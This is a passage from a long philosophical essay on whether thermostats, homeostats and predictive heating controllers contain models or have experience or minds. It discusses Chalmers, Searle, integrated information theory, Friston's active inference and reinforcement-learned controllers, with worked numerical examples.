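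Ruffini also says that a good regulator behaves as if it had an objective and a planner. The objective is to make the recording as simple as possible. The planner is only the rule that links what the regulator has received to what it does next, and he accepts that every deterministic regulator has one. He does not claim that the thermostat compares possible futures.

Shared information is also a weak sense of "model". Two thermostats of the same design share nearly all their information, but neither regulates the other, and few people would say that one contains a model of the other. The measure is symmetrical, so by this standard a house models its thermostat exactly as much as the thermostat models the house.

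## Chalmers' thermostat and the argument that it may have experience

A thermostat could contain a model of its room, and even have beliefs about it, without having any experience. David Chalmers raised the question of whether thermostats have experience in a reply to Dan Lloyd, a fellow philosopher who had proposed small connectionist networks, made of simple units that pass signals to one another, as models of consciousness. One of Lloyd's examples was NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English.

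In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers asked why the argument that networks have experience shouldn't extend to a thermostat, which also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output. Lloyd wanted the distinctions a model draws to match distinctions in the world as people experience it, and a thermostat distinguishes hot from cold. Unlike a thermostat, Lloyd's networks hold several pieces of information in the same units at once, much as a person takes in many aspects of a cottage at a glance. Chalmers proposed a two-unit "superthermostat" that would do this too, but argued that it was unnecessary because a traumatised creature that could sense only hot and cold would still have experience.

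He thought this result contained an insight as well as a mistake. The insight is that it is very hard to say what kind of processing experience requires. If experience required the ability to report, dogs and cats would have none. Requiring thought about one's own states also seems too strict, since people see the edges of their visual field without thinking about doing so. Complexity by itself does not explain experience either. Life needs complexity for adaptation and reproduction, but nobody has identified what complexity would do for experience.

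Lloyd conceded that NETtalk has no experience and called it only a model of experience. Chalmers replied that a model has to explain something, and he found nothing in a network or a thermostat that explains why processing should come with experience. A bigger network would explain more abilities but would not answer this question.

### Information with two aspects

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) takes the possibility of a conscious thermostat more seriously. He argues that even a complete physical account of the brain would not explain why people have experiences. He concludes that experience is a basic feature of the world, and that laws of its own connect it to physical processes. He calls this view naturalistic dualism. The thermostat appears in a chapter about what those laws might be, and he warns that the chapter's ideas are the most likely in the book to be entirely wrong.

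Chalmers proposes information, in a sense adapted from Shannon, as the connecting link. An information state is one state out of a set of possible ones, and it need not be about anything. A light switch can rest in countless positions, but the lamp is on in some of them and off in the others, so the switch has two information states. In general, two physical states count as the same information state if they have the same effect along a given causal pathway, here the one from the switch to the lamp. A dimmer has a continuous range of information states. A scratch on the back of a compact disc does not affect the player, so it does not change the disc's information state.

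Experiences can be arranged in the same way. Colours vary along three dimensions, and each colour someone sees is one point in that space. Something in the visual cortex must vary along three dimensions too, because people can match colours and say which are darker. Chalmers generalises from cases like this to the double-aspect principle, that information has a physical aspect and an experiential one. Whenever someone has an experience, the brain is in an information state with the same structure. Conversely, at least some physical information states come with an experience, and in the unrestricted version of the principle, all of them do.

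Chalmers also links experience to information because information may help explain why people talk about experience as they do. The processes that lead to speech have access only to a colour's position among the possible colours, not to wavelengths of light or the firing of neurons. Such a system could tell red from green without being able to say how, so we would expect it to report that the two simply differ in quality. If information states explain why people judge that they have experiences, Chalmers finds it natural to suppose that the same states underlie the experiences themselves. The argument is ingenious, but it doesn't support the idea that a thermostat is conscious, because a thermostat makes no judgments about its experience.

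### Three states and three experiences

The thermostat in the book has three states, one that starts the heating, one that starts the cooling and one that does neither. Under the unrestricted principle, a different experience goes with each state. Chalmers first compares these experiences to an all-black, an all-white and an all-grey visual field, then says that even this is far too rich, because a visual field has dimensions. The thermostat's experiences would differ from one another but have no further structure. People could not imagine them, just as a blind person cannot imagine sight.

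The thermostat in the heated house only controls a heater, so it has two such states. Any experience would therefore change only when the contacts opened or closed, not during the slow warming and cooling in between. Chalmers does not know whether a device has any experience while it stays in one state, but he suspects that experience requires some activity.

Chalmers also denies that a thermostat thinks, or that it is intelligent or conscious of itself, and refers readers to McCarthy for the claim that it has beliefs. Strictly, he says, the experiences are associated with the thermostat, as a person's experiences are associated with a brain, and one should not expect to find a subject inside. He allows that a thermostat may have only proto-experience, an unfamiliar property that makes up experience but is not itself experience. That sounds less strange, but nobody knows what such a property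 would be like.

### From people to slugs

Chalmers reaches the thermostat by starting with people and moving to simpler and simpler systems. He sees little reason to doubt that dogs and mice have experience, and he finds it natural to suppose that each visual distinction a mouse uses goes with a difference in what it experiences. He applies the same reasoning to lizards, fish and slugs. If experience stopped somewhere among them, it would either vanish abruptly from an animal with fairly complex perception or dwindle faster than perception did, so that some animals would discriminate a great deal and experience very little. Chalmers thinks it at least as plausible that experience and perception get simpler together. The simplest experience would then belong to a system with the simplest perception, such as a thermostat. He calls this "as natural a way as any" for things to go, but says the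 argument does not demonstrate it.

The argument works best for similar animals that differ mainly in how much they can discriminate. But a slug, unlike a thermostat, has a nervous system, learns and keeps itself alive. Anyone who thinks experience requires one of these can say that it stops somewhere between the two. Others would put the limit higher, at the ability to plan. Chalmers answers that none of these properties is obviously required. That is fair, but it isn't obvious that discrimination is enough either, and not knowing which property matters is not evidence for the one that slugs and thermostats share.

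The argument also applies to things simpler than a thermostat. A light switch has two information states, and a rock has several as it expands and contracts in the sun. Chalmers accepts that experience would then be everywhere. He would say that the rock contains conscious systems, but not that the rock itself is conscious. Some readers will reject the unrestricted principle because it puts experience everywhere, while others will agree with Chalmers that this makes experience a more ordinary part of nature.

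### Would any threshold be arbitrary?

Chalmers argues that it would be odd if a system with n elements had no experience and one with n + 1 elements did. The word "bald" is vague, so there need not be an exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. But Chalmers finds it much less plausible that there could be no fact about whether a system has experience. If experience begins at some threshold, that threshold must therefore be exact, and any exact point seems arbitrary. A theory on which even the simplest systems have experience needs no such threshold.

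However, exact thresholds are common in nature, and they stop looking arbitrary once we know the law behind them. The two simplified units of the homeostat return to rest if the product of their connections is 0.99 and run away if it is 1.01, and the equations show why the boundary is at 1. A threshold at a particular number of elements looks arbitrary because the number probably isn't what matters. A threshold where some kind of organisation, such as feedback, first appears would look much less arbitrary.

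One can also dispute the claim about vagueness. Someone who thinks experience is just a brain process can accept borderline cases, because a process can be partly under way. Chalmers says that indeterminacy is especially implausible if experience cannot be analysed into anything simpler, so the argument is strongest for people who already accept his dualism. Proto-experience would weaken it even for them because, as he points out, experience built from simpler properties might appear gradually.

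### Basic properties and well-understood machines

Chalmers expects experience to be widespread if it is a basic property, like mass and charge. He thinks it would be strange, though not contradictory, for a basic property to first appear late in the history of the universe and only in a few complex systems.

The comparison with mass and charge is weaker than it looks. Physicists treat mass and charge as basic because they need them to explain how even the simplest things behave. Nobody needs experience to explain how a thermostat behaves, as Chalmers insists. He counts experience as basic because nothing else explains it, but such a property could still be rare.

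Many people dismiss the conscious thermostat because they know exactly how a thermostat works and see no room in it for experience. Chalmers replies that brains are in the same position, because even when scientists understand every process in a brain, they will have found nothing that requires them to mention experience. To the objection that nobody puts experience into a thermostat when building it, he answers that parents don't put experience into a baby's brain either.

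If Chalmers' dualism is right, this is a good reply, but it only removes an objection. Everyone knows of at least one brain that has experience and can reasonably extend the conclusion to similar brains, but there is no known case of a conscious thermostat to start from.

### Searle's review

Searle reviewed *The Conscious Mind* in the *New York Review of Books* in 1997 and treated conscious thermostats as one of several absurd consequences of its approach. Chalmers replied that he had explored the idea without endorsing it, and that his main arguments did not depend on it. This matches the book, where he says he is much more confident of dualism than of the view that experience is everywhere. Searle still held that particular biological processes in brains cause consciousness, and that there is therefore no reason to take seriously the suggestion that a device with nothing like those processes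 is conscious.

Searle had taken the same position about belief in 1980. The position is a reasonable inference from the known cases, but those cases do not show which features of a nervous system matter. Chalmers argues that the material does not matter. He imagines a surgeon replacing someone's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. The person would go on saying and noticing the same things throughout, and Chalmers finds it incredible that their experience could fade or change without their noticing.

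Even if that argument succeeds, it gives little support to the idea that a thermostat may have experience. The silicon brain keeps the whole organisation of a human brain, which a thermostat doesn't have. The argument therefore counters the objection that thermostats are made of the wrong material, but one can still object that they have the wrong organisation.

### Which information counts?

In the early 1990s, Searle had also argued that information processing exists only relative to an observer who interprets it. If so, it could hardly be the basis of experience, because a person can be in pain without an observer.

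Information, as Chalmers defines it, does not need anyone to interpret it. The heater starts when the contacts close, whether or not anyone knows what the contacts are for. But the definition does require a causal pathway, and every device has many. The thermostat in the heated house has two states along the pathway to the heater, and a continuous range of states along the pathway from the strip to the air it pushes aside. If someone cuts the wires, the contacts make no difference to the heater, but they still click, which makes a difference to the air. Under the unrestricted principle, each of these pathways should come with its own experiences.

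Chalmers recognises the problem and worries about it more in brains than in thermostats. Slightly different ways of dividing up the processes in his own head would give him "a number of very close but slightly different phenomenal relatives". He responds similarly to the objection that most of the information in a brain is unconscious. That information may come with experience too, he says, but the experience belongs to another subject in the same head.

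Chalmers calls the thermostat's three-state information space "canonical". He thinks a rock has no such space because nobody picks out a rock as a device that processes information. But people pick out the thermostat as such a device because they bought it to run the heating. If this determines which experiences belong to the thermostat, then those experiences depend on an observer, and Searle's objection applies again.

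To avoid implying so many experiences, Chalmers considers restricting the principle. It might apply only to amplified information, meaning information that goes on to have large effects, or only to information carried by certain active or natural kinds of causation. He does not settle on a restriction, but he guesses that there is one and that thermostats satisfy it. A thermostat seems to satisfy the first, since a slight movement of its strip controls 3 kW of heating.

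### Photodiodes and loops

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, removes the need to choose a pathway. It counts only the difference that a system, acting as a whole, makes to itself. A camera chip with a million photodiodes, sensors that each register light or dark, has 2 to the power of one million possible states. But the photodiodes do not affect one another, so cutting the chip into a million pieces would not change what any of them does. According to the theory, the chip as a whole therefore has no experience, whereas under Chalmers' unrestricted principle it would have a very large number of experiences.

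In 2008 Tononi used integrated information theory to credit a single photodiode with exactly 1 bit of consciousness. Under the stricter version of the theory that he published with Masafumi Oizumi and Larissa Albantakis in 2014, a photodiode that merely passes on a signal has none. Their minimally conscious photodiode has two parts, a detector and a predictor. Light switches on the detector, the detector switches on the predictor, and the predictor feeds back to the detector. Each part affects what the other does next, and cutting either connection would end this mutual influence.

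A thermostat has a feedback loop too, but most of it lies outside the thermostat. It runs from the strip to the contacts, then through the heater and the air in the room back to the strip. To assess the thermostat by itself, the theory holds everything outside it fixed. If the room stays at 20 °C whatever the contacts do, the contacts can't affect the strip by that route. The loop that makes the thermostat a regulator therefore adds nothing to its integrated information.

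The small magnet beside the contacts complicates this, because at a fixed 20 °C it keeps closed contacts closed, while open ones stay open. The thermostat's next state therefore depends on its present state as well as on the room's temperature. If the strip and the contacts count as two parts that act on each other, a thermostat with a magnet might have a trace of experience, and one without a magnet would have none. But one of the contacts is fixed to the strip, and if the strip and contacts therefore count as one part, there is nothing to integrate under the 2014 theory.

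One could instead draw the boundary around the whole house, which contains the entire loop. Under the theory, when two systems overlap, only the one with more integrated information can have experience. If that is the house, any experience belongs to the house and not to the thermostat.

### A probability of 0.000

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) combines many theories of consciousness in one calculation. It sorts the theories into five levels, according to whether consciousness depends on a system's behaviour, its computations, the causal structure of its hardware, its organisation as a living thing or its interactions with its surroundings. Across the levels it lists 37 indicators, such as a self-model, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and the possibility of ceasing to exist. Having an indicator raises the probability that a system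 meets the requirements for consciousness at that level, and lacking it lowers the probability. Results at one level also affect the others. The final figure is an average over the levels, weighted equally in the main examples.

They grant the thermostat 2 of the 37 indicators, "with considerable charity", because it responds in proportion to events and performs a sort of homeostatic regulation. The result is 0.000 to three decimal places. A healthy adult human with all 37 gets 1.000, and a fly gets 0.913 on indicators they made up for illustration.

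A simplified calculation shows how the figure gets so low. Suppose that all the indicators bear on a single question, that the odds start even, and that each indicator present doubles the odds of consciousness while each one absent halves them. With 2 present and 35 absent, the odds are 2² × 2⁻³⁵, or about 1 in 8.6 billion.

This result depends on counting every missing indicator as evidence against experience. If simple systems could have simple experience without metacognition or a self-model, lacking these would not count against them, and the odds would barely move. Chandaria and colleagues warn that an indicator that is informative about people may not be informative about very different systems, and that one that cannot apply to a system should not count either way. But their online tool uses one set of figures, based on people, for every system. Some absences also count more than once,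 because the seven indicators for computation reappear as seven for causal structure. A thermostat is therefore marked down at both levels for lacking a self-model.

They also chose the thermostat as a check on the model. If the result had been 0.4, they would presumably have concluded that the model was flawed, not that thermostats might be conscious. The result of 0.000 shows that the model matches common opinion about thermostats, so it gives someone who shares Chalmers' doubts about that opinion no new reason to drop them.

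### No thermostats, but some controllers

Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, starts from a different question: which physical process, if any, could be the one that has the experience? The paper is mainly a criticism of claims that chatbots are conscious. It proposes four conditions:

- The process continues through an unbroken chain of physical causes.
- It settles for itself which of several alternatives to take, and this makes a difference to what follows.
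- What it does at one time changes the conditions under which it settles something later.
- The consequences stay within its own history, so a copy cannot take them over.

A process that meets all four conditions is a candidate for having experience. Khadangi then makes the stronger conjecture that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient for minimal experience.

Khadangi thinks an ordinary thermostat fails the conjecture's test because its switching need not alter the organisation that produces its later switching. An owner could replace it with an equivalent one without interrupting any accumulated history. But a bacterium might pass the test, and so might a controller that keeps learning. If they do, the conjecture implies that they have minimal experience, however simple they are, and Khadangi refuses to add a complexity requirement just to exclude them.

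The homeostat seems to pass the test. It changes its own settings, and the setting it stops at determines how its needles move from then on. A second homeostat with the same settings would not have gone through the same search. The ultrastable thermostat, which can swap its own wires, seems to pass for a similar reason, though it differs from an ordinary thermostat by only one switch.

It is less clear that the ordinary thermostat fails. Khadangi says that the change in the third condition can be brief and need not involve learning. Each time an ordinary thermostat switches, it changes the temperature at which it will switch next. An owner could replace the thermostat, but that should not matter, because Khadangi also says that an unused backup has no bearing on whether a process is a subject. To exclude the ordinary thermostat, one has to require a change in the rule it follows as well as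 in its state. The ultrastable thermostat meets this stricter requirement.

Either way, the argument depends on the conjecture to get from the conditions to experience. Khadangi acknowledges that one can imagine a "liability zombie", a system that meets all four conditions and feels nothing, and that the formal definitions cannot rule it out. The paper's experiments on language models test only whether researchers can measure the causal relations involved, and Khadangi says they provide no evidence of experience. The conjecture would gain support if the conditions held in animals that other evidence suggests are conscious, and failed when those animals lost consciousness. Nobody can run the same comparison on a homeostat, because there is no other evidence about when, if ever, a homeostat is conscious.

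## A heating controller that plans, and planning as a threshold for mind

Unlike a thermostat or a homeostat, a heating controller can compare possible futures before it acts, using a weather forecast and the equation for the house. Yet several supporters of active inference think that cognition, or even consciousness, begins with this ability.

### Choosing a schedule before the cold arrives

Suppose the owner of the heated house accepts any temperature from 19 to 21 °C. It is now 20 °C indoors and 5 °C outdoors. In an hour, according to the forecast, the outdoor temperature will drop to −12 °C and stay there for five hours. At −12 °C, even full power can hold the house only at 18 °C. If the house is at T₀ when the cold arrives, its temperature after t hours at full power is

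T = 18 + (T₀ − 18)e^(−0.2t).

A house that starts at 20 °C falls below 19 °C after about three and a half hours and ends at about 18.7 °C. A thermostat, which relies on feedback, cannot prevent this. A predictive controller can, by working through these steps:

1. It reads the indoor temperature and the forecast.
2. It lists several heating schedules for the next six hours.
3. It uses the equation for the house to calculate the temperatures that each schedule would produce.
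4. It rejects the schedules that leave the comfort range and picks the one that uses the least electricity from the rest.
5. It follows that schedule for a few minutes, measures the temperature again and starts over.

Engineers call this model predictive control. The table compares four schedules, all of which run the heater at full power once the cold arrives.

| In the hour before the cold | Temperature when the cold arrives | Temperature five hours later | Time outside the range | Electricity used |
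|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the house at 20 °C | 20.0 °C | 18.7 °C | 1 h 32 min | 16.5 kWh |
| Preheat to 20.5 °C | 20.5 °C | 18.9 °C | 25 min | 16.8 kWh |
| Preheat to 21 °C | 21.0 °C | 19.1 °C | None | 17.0 kWh |
| Full power for the whole hour | 22.7 °C | 19.7 °C | 2 h 55 min | 18.0 kWh |

The controller preheats the house to 21 °C, starting about 21 minutes before the cold arrives. The other three futures never happen, but the controller had to calculate them to choose. Its counterfactual depth is how far it represents what would happen under actions it has not taken.

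### A fixed rule that behaves the same

A much simpler controller could follow one rule: if the forecast is for five hours at −12 °C, heat the house to 21 °C just before the cold arrives, then run the heater at full power until the cold ends. On this night, it would produce the same temperatures as the predictive controller.

Psychologists draw a similar distinction between habits and goal-directed actions. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, explain both within a single scheme and suggest how evolution might have led from simple controllers to more complex ones.

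A change in insulation shows the difference between the two heating controllers. Suppose builders insulate the roof, which reduces the leak from 0.2 to 0.15, and someone enters the new figure into both controllers. The predictive controller calculates that 2.4 kW will hold the house at 20 °C even when it is −12 °C outdoors, so it doesn't preheat. The fixed-rule controller doesn't use the figure, so it preheats as before, and five hours at full power bring the house to nearly 25 °C. To correct this, someone would have to rewrite the rule, or the rule would have to be adjusted by trial and error over a series of cold nights.

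The test shows less than it may seem to. A longer rule could include separate instructions for several different leaks. A controller could also use a formula. If the leak is k, full power can hold the house at T_f = −12 + 6/k degrees, and the house will end the cold spell at exactly 19 °C if it starts at

T₀ = T_f + (19 − T_f)e^(5k).

This gives 20.7 °C for the old leak and 9 °C for the new one, so the insulated house needs no preheating. A controller with this formula would adjust to the new insulation immediately, without ever comparing one schedule with another. Passing the test shows that a controller can use information about the house to predict what will happen, but not that it considers alternatives. An engineer can find out whether it does by reading its program, but this is much harder to determine in animals.

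An experiment on *E. coli* illustrates the problem. These bacteria get warmer when an animal swallows them, and then run short of oxygen. Kiverstein and Sims (2021), in *Is free-energy minimisation the mark of the cognitive?*, describe how Tagkopoulos and colleagues found that warming the bacteria from 25 to 37 °C was enough to make them reduce their oxygen-based respiration before the oxygen fell. The researchers then let bacteria evolve in conditions where warming was followed by more oxygen, and the bacteria stopped responding this way, which shows that the response wasn't an unavoidable result of their chemistry. But the change took generations of selection, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a bacterium compares possible futures. Its response to warmth looks more like the fixed preheating rule.

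### Expected free energy

Active inference scores possible courses of action by their expected free energy, which depends on the sensations each would probably produce. Ordinary free energy, which can describe even a steam-engine governor, depends instead on the sensations a system already has.

It is the sum of two terms. Let Q(o) be the probability of an outcome o if the system takes a certain course of action, and let P(o) be the probability that the system's preferences give to that outcome. The first term, called risk, measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones:

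risk = Σ Q(o) log₂[Q(o)/P(o)].

The other term, ambiguity, measures how unpredictable the sensations would be, on average, even to someone who knew the true state of the world. A faulty thermometer that gives different readings at the same temperature adds ambiguity.

Suppose the heating controller's preferences give a probability of 99% to a comfortable house and 1% to a cold one. Because the forecast may be wrong, the controller assigns the house a 20% chance of staying comfortable if it holds the temperature at 20 °C and a 90% chance if it preheats. The risk is then about 4.6 bits for holding and 0.2 bits for preheating. With an accurate thermometer, the ambiguity is zero in both cases, so preheating has the better (lower) score.

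The same total also equals the expected cost of the outcomes minus the expected information gain. Friston illustrates both parts in *Am I Self-Conscious?* (2018). Not looking directly at the sun avoids a costly surprise, and turning on the light in a dark room gains information.

Suppose the controller in the heated house assigns a 50% probability to a window having been left open, which would double the leak. If it turns off the heater for ten minutes while it is still 5 °C outdoors, the house will cool by about half a degree with the window closed and about one degree with it open. This test provides 1 bit of information, so it improves the overall score as long as the loss of comfort subtracts less than 1 bit. A predictive controller whose score includes only discomfort and electricity assigns no value to information in itself.

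But an ordinary predictive controller also counts as minimising expected free energy if it is certain what each schedule will do. The expected free energy is then just −log₂ P(o), and a designer can choose P so that each extra unit of discomfort or electricity halves the probability of an outcome, which leaves the ranking of the schedules unchanged.

### A virus and a vegan

Friston's proposal about consciousness responds to a problem with his own theory. Anything that keeps returning to the same few states tends to avoid improbable ones, so one can describe it as making inferences that reduce surprise. This description fits viruses, evolution and even a drop of oil in water, which keeps its size while a drop of ink disperses. Friston doubts that evolution is conscious, so he asks how a conscious being, such as a person, differs from a virus.

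His answer is that the vegan has a model extended in time. The argument has five steps:

1. A system's actions change what it senses.
2. These changes come after the actions, so a system can infer them only if it has a model of the future.
3. The further ahead the model extends, the more possible outcomes it contains, like a tree with more and more branches.
4. The system can do only one thing at a time, so it simulates several futures and selects the action with the least surprising outcome.
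5. A system like this acts with a purpose and has beliefs about what it is like to act, which makes it plausible to call it conscious.

A virus may be well adapted, but natural selection determines which competing viruses survive, whereas the vegan chooses between possible futures. The homeostat falls between the two because it selects among its own settings, but only by trying them out.

The first four steps describe the predictive heating controller quite well. The fifth introduces experience, and it depends on an ambiguity. The controller has a belief about what the house will be like if it turns on the heater, but that belief is about a temperature, not about a feeling. Friston's glossary defines consciousness as the process of inference. This makes the last step much easier, but consciousness in that sense is not what Chalmers meant by experience.

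Friston also appeals to evidence from sleep and brain injury. An unconscious person may still have reflexes, but these respond only to the present. He suggests that the depth of a person's model shrinks during sleep and recovers during the day. He notes that researchers often test barely conscious patients by asking them to imagine an activity, such as playing tennis.

A patient whose brain responds appropriately to this request is very probably conscious. But a patient who can't understand the request, or can't imagine playing tennis, may still feel pain. The evidence therefore supports planning as a sign of consciousness better than as a requirement for it. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019), which also uses Friston's theory, bases consciousness on homeostasis and feelings about the body's needs. On that view, someone short of oxygen could have a conscious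 feeling without comparing possible futures.

### From reacting to imagining

In *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) use planning to mark the beginning of cognition rather than of consciousness. They describe three versions of an imaginary bacterium. The last column of the table gives the heating controller closest to each.

| Kind of agent | What the imaginary bacterium does | Heating controller |
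|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Swims on while food increases and turns at random when it decreases | Thermostat |
| Hierarchical | Also uses an internal clock to save costly chemical work for warm times of day | Controller with a 24-hour oscillator |
| Counterfactual | Also works out what each move would lead to in different surroundings | Predictive controller |

Corcoran and colleagues compare the minimal agent to Ashby's homeostat and describe it as locked in a "perpetual present". The agent can't tell a real decline in food from a brief dip, so it may turn away from a good patch by mistake.

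The hierarchical agent can ignore such dips because it also tracks slower changes. It starts its daily activity at the usual time even on an unusually cold morning, which wastes some energy that day but works well on average. But a sudden change, such as moving from a European winter to an Australian summer, would leave its expectations wrong for a long time.

The counterfactual agent can respond to new conditions by simulating them. If sunlight dries up its food, for example, it may be better off staying in a shady patch where food is running low than turning at random into the sun. It can also seek information before deciding.

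Corcoran and colleagues place the boundary of cognition between hierarchical and counterfactual agents, so they think allostasis, adjusting the body before a need arises, isn't enough for cognition. By this standard, the fixed preheating rule isn't cognitive, even though it acts before the house gets cold.

Kiverstein and Sims disagree. They think allostatic control is enough for cognition, so plants and bacteria have cognition too. In their view, an organism can minimise expected free energy without imagining alternatives. They cite a simulation by Tschantz and colleagues in which artificial bacteria had to balance feeding with exploring. Those that chose actions to minimise expected free energy learned the most useful models of their surroundings.

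The simulation shows that expected free energy is a useful score, but not that real bacteria calculate it. One can still describe the *E. coli* that respond to warmth as minimising expected free energy, since they accept a less efficient metabolism now to avoid a worse problem later. But the fixed preheating rule fits the same description, because it uses extra electricity now to avoid a cold house later. If fitting the description is enough for cognition, Kiverstein and Sims need another reason to exclude the rule, for example that a heating controller isn't alive.

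*Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive* points out that both sides of this dispute work within active inference. The framework's mathematics evidently doesn't determine where cognition begins. Corcoran and colleagues likewise consider the free-energy principle neutral on how life and cognition are related.

### Clocks on a beam and animals by a river

In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) draw a similar line for autonomy, the ability of a system to change its own relation to its surroundings. They start with two pendulum clocks hanging from a beam that can move slightly. Each pendulum affects the other through the beam, and their swings become coordinated. The state of one then carries information about the state of the other, so one can describe the clocks as inferring each other's states. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this mere active inference.

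In adaptive active inference, a system uses a model of its own future to choose the action with the lowest expected free energy. The pendulum clocks can't do this. Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest that if they could, they might jump from beam to beam looking for other pendulums.

Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that every living thing needs a model extended in time because it has to keep certain quantities within bounds. This doesn't follow, since a thermostat keeps a room's temperature within bounds without any model of the future. Corcoran and colleagues' minimal agent also regulates itself without one, although they suspect that all real organisms are more complex.

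Another example from Kirchhoff and colleagues has the same weakness. An animal that can't swim keeps away from a riverbank, supposedly because it infers what would happen if it fell in. They explain that natural selection could give animals this expectation after some of their relatives had drowned, but it could just as well produce a fixed rule to keep away from rivers. A version of the insulation test would help tell these explanations apart. An animal that predicts the effects of its actions should be willing to cross once it learns that the river has frozen solid, whereas an animal with only the inherited rule should stay away.

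### Does the heating controller have a mind?

The predictive controller seems to meet the formal conditions for planning. Its model predicts six hours ahead and separates the effects of its own heating from those of the weather. It compares several courses of action before taking one. Anyone who thinks that mind begins with planning has to accept that the controller has a mind or say that a mind requires something in addition to planning.

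The controller is easiest to accept if the claim is about cognition. Corcoran and colleagues define cognition by what a system computes, and they would count *E. coli* as cognitive if experiments showed that it sought information to plan its movements. They state their criterion only for biological systems, but that kind of definition gives no reason to exclude a machine that does the same computation. They could include the controller without claiming that it feels anything.

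It is much harder to accept that the controller is conscious. Suppose an engineer runs it once for every likely combination of forecast and indoor temperature, stores the chosen schedules in a table and then deletes the equation. The house will stay just as warm, at least until the insulation changes. But if planning made the controller conscious, replacing the equation with a table ended its consciousness.

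People also turn plans into habits, and someone who cycles to work by habit doesn't become unconscious on the way. A defender of the threshold can reply that the cyclist, unlike the table, is still able to plan. That is reasonable, but it makes consciousness depend on an ability the cyclist may not be using at the time.

Another option is to require a living body, or at least a system that maintains itself. This requirement has theoretical grounds. Friston's argument starts with things that keep themselves in existence, and Kirchhoff and colleagues connect adaptive active inference with how a cell produces the boundary between itself and its surroundings. The heating controller doesn't maintain itself. It keeps working even if the house cools to 10 °C and the owner suffers. As with Jonas' torpedo, the goal belongs to a larger system, here the household.

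However, a bacterium maintains itself whether or not it plans. Anyone who holds that mind requires both self-maintenance and planning has to explain what they contribute together. One possible answer is that a system that compares futures has a mind only if the outcome matters to it. But an engineer could build a controller whose circuits fail permanently below 15 °C, so that heating the house keeps the controller running. Few people would think that this gives it a mind. Requiring a system to produce its own parts, as a cell does, would exclude this controller, but then whether a system has a mind would depend mostly on that requirement rather than on planning.

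Treating planning as necessary but not sufficient means the heating controller is no longer a counterexample. But it also gives up much of Friston's proposal, since he treats the self-consciousness that comes with this kind of inference as the defining feature of consciousness. The view would still fail if a newborn baby can feel pain before it can compare possible futures, because planning then wouldn't be necessary for experience. A defender could reply that the baby has a very short-range model of what its movements will do. The question would then be how far ahead a creature must be able to predict.

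### How far ahead is far enough?

According to *Conscious active inference I* (2025), depth can be measured by how far ahead an agent looks and how many possible futures it can consider. A heating controller that chooses between no power, half power and full power every hour has 3 possible schedules for one hour, 243 for five hours and about 282 billion for a day. In Friston's account of sleep, depth can also rise and fall, and Corcoran and colleagues accept that animals that can plan may differ greatly in how well they do it.

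A quantity that comes in degrees can still have a clear starting point. Some people have more children than others, but having one child is definitely different from having none. In the same way, a controller that compares two possible futures is different from one that compares none.

The difficulty is that even a very simple controller can compare two futures. It could predict the indoor temperature one minute ahead, with the heater on and with it off, and choose whichever option brings the house closer to 20 °C. When it is 5 °C outdoors and about 20 °C indoors, a minute of heating warms the house by 0.05 degrees, and a minute without heating cools it by the same amount. The controller therefore turns the heater on below 20 °C and off above it, just like a thermostat without a magnet. If comparing two futures is the threshold for mind, this controller has a mind and the thermostat doesn't,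 even though both switch the heater at the same temperature.

One could require deeper planning, but any particular number of minutes or schedules would be hard to justify, and Chalmers' objection to arbitrary thresholds would apply. One could also require a system to seek information before it acts. That would exclude the one-minute controller, but a designer could give the predictive controller this ability by adding one term to its score. Corcoran and colleagues say that if complex cognition simply emerges as anticipatory regulation becomes more elaborate, it would be better to think of a single scale on which cognition gradually fades into simpler kinds of control.

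## Simple controllers trained by machine learning

An engineer who builds a predictive heating controller gives it an equation for the house, and that equation is its model. It is harder to tell whether a controller trained by trial and error contains a model, because nobody gives it an equation and after training it consists of a few hundred unlabelled numbers.

### Learning to heat a house

Suppose a small neural network decides every ten minutes whether to run the heater of the heated house at full power or turn it off. Its only input is the indoor temperature. Its outputs are two estimates of future discomfort, one for each choice. Discomfort is the number of degrees between the house and 20 °C at the end of each ten minutes, and each later period counts 10% less than the one before. The estimates depend on the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, which start out random.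 Training repeats four steps:

1. The network usually makes the choice with the lower estimate. Now and then it chooses at random, so that it also learns what the other choice leads to.
2. Ten minutes later, the training program notes the new temperature and the discomfort.
3. The program adds 90% of the lower estimate at the new temperature. The sum is usually better than the old estimate because part of it is an observation.
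4. The program adjusts the weights to move the old estimate slightly towards the sum.

For example, the network might estimate that heating will lead to 5 points of discomfort when it is 5 °C outdoors and 19 °C indoors. It heats, and the house reaches about 19.5 °C, which adds 0.5 points of discomfort. If the lower of the network's estimates at 19.5 °C is 2, the sum is 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3. The original estimate then moves a tenth of the way from 5 to 2.3, to 4.73.

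Engineers call this method model-free because the program waits to read the next temperature from the thermometer instead of predicting it. After enough practice on days like this one, the network will heat below 20 °C and stop above it, which is the same rule that a thermostat without a magnet follows.

The estimates contain more information than the policy. If they are accurate, someone who knows how the program counts discomfort can use the estimate for heating at 15 °C to work out what temperature the heating leads to. The weights therefore contain information about how fast the house warms up, although the program uses almost none of it to choose between on and off.

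### Three ways to look for a model

The term "world model" covers learned simulators, networks that generate video and much else. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says such a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. For a heating controller, these might include the weather or the effect of the heater.

Researchers can first try to read a network's internal states. Suppose the controller also has a memory, a few numbers it carries from one decision to the next. A researcher records these numbers on many days and trains a second, simpler network, called a probe, to predict the outdoor temperature from them. If the probe succeeds on new days, the memory carries information about the outdoor temperature. Li and colleagues used this approach in 2022 to read the state of a game board from a network's activity. But Richens, Abel and colleagues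 (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a probe learns from the correct answers, so it can be unclear whether the model is in the network, in the probe or partly in both.

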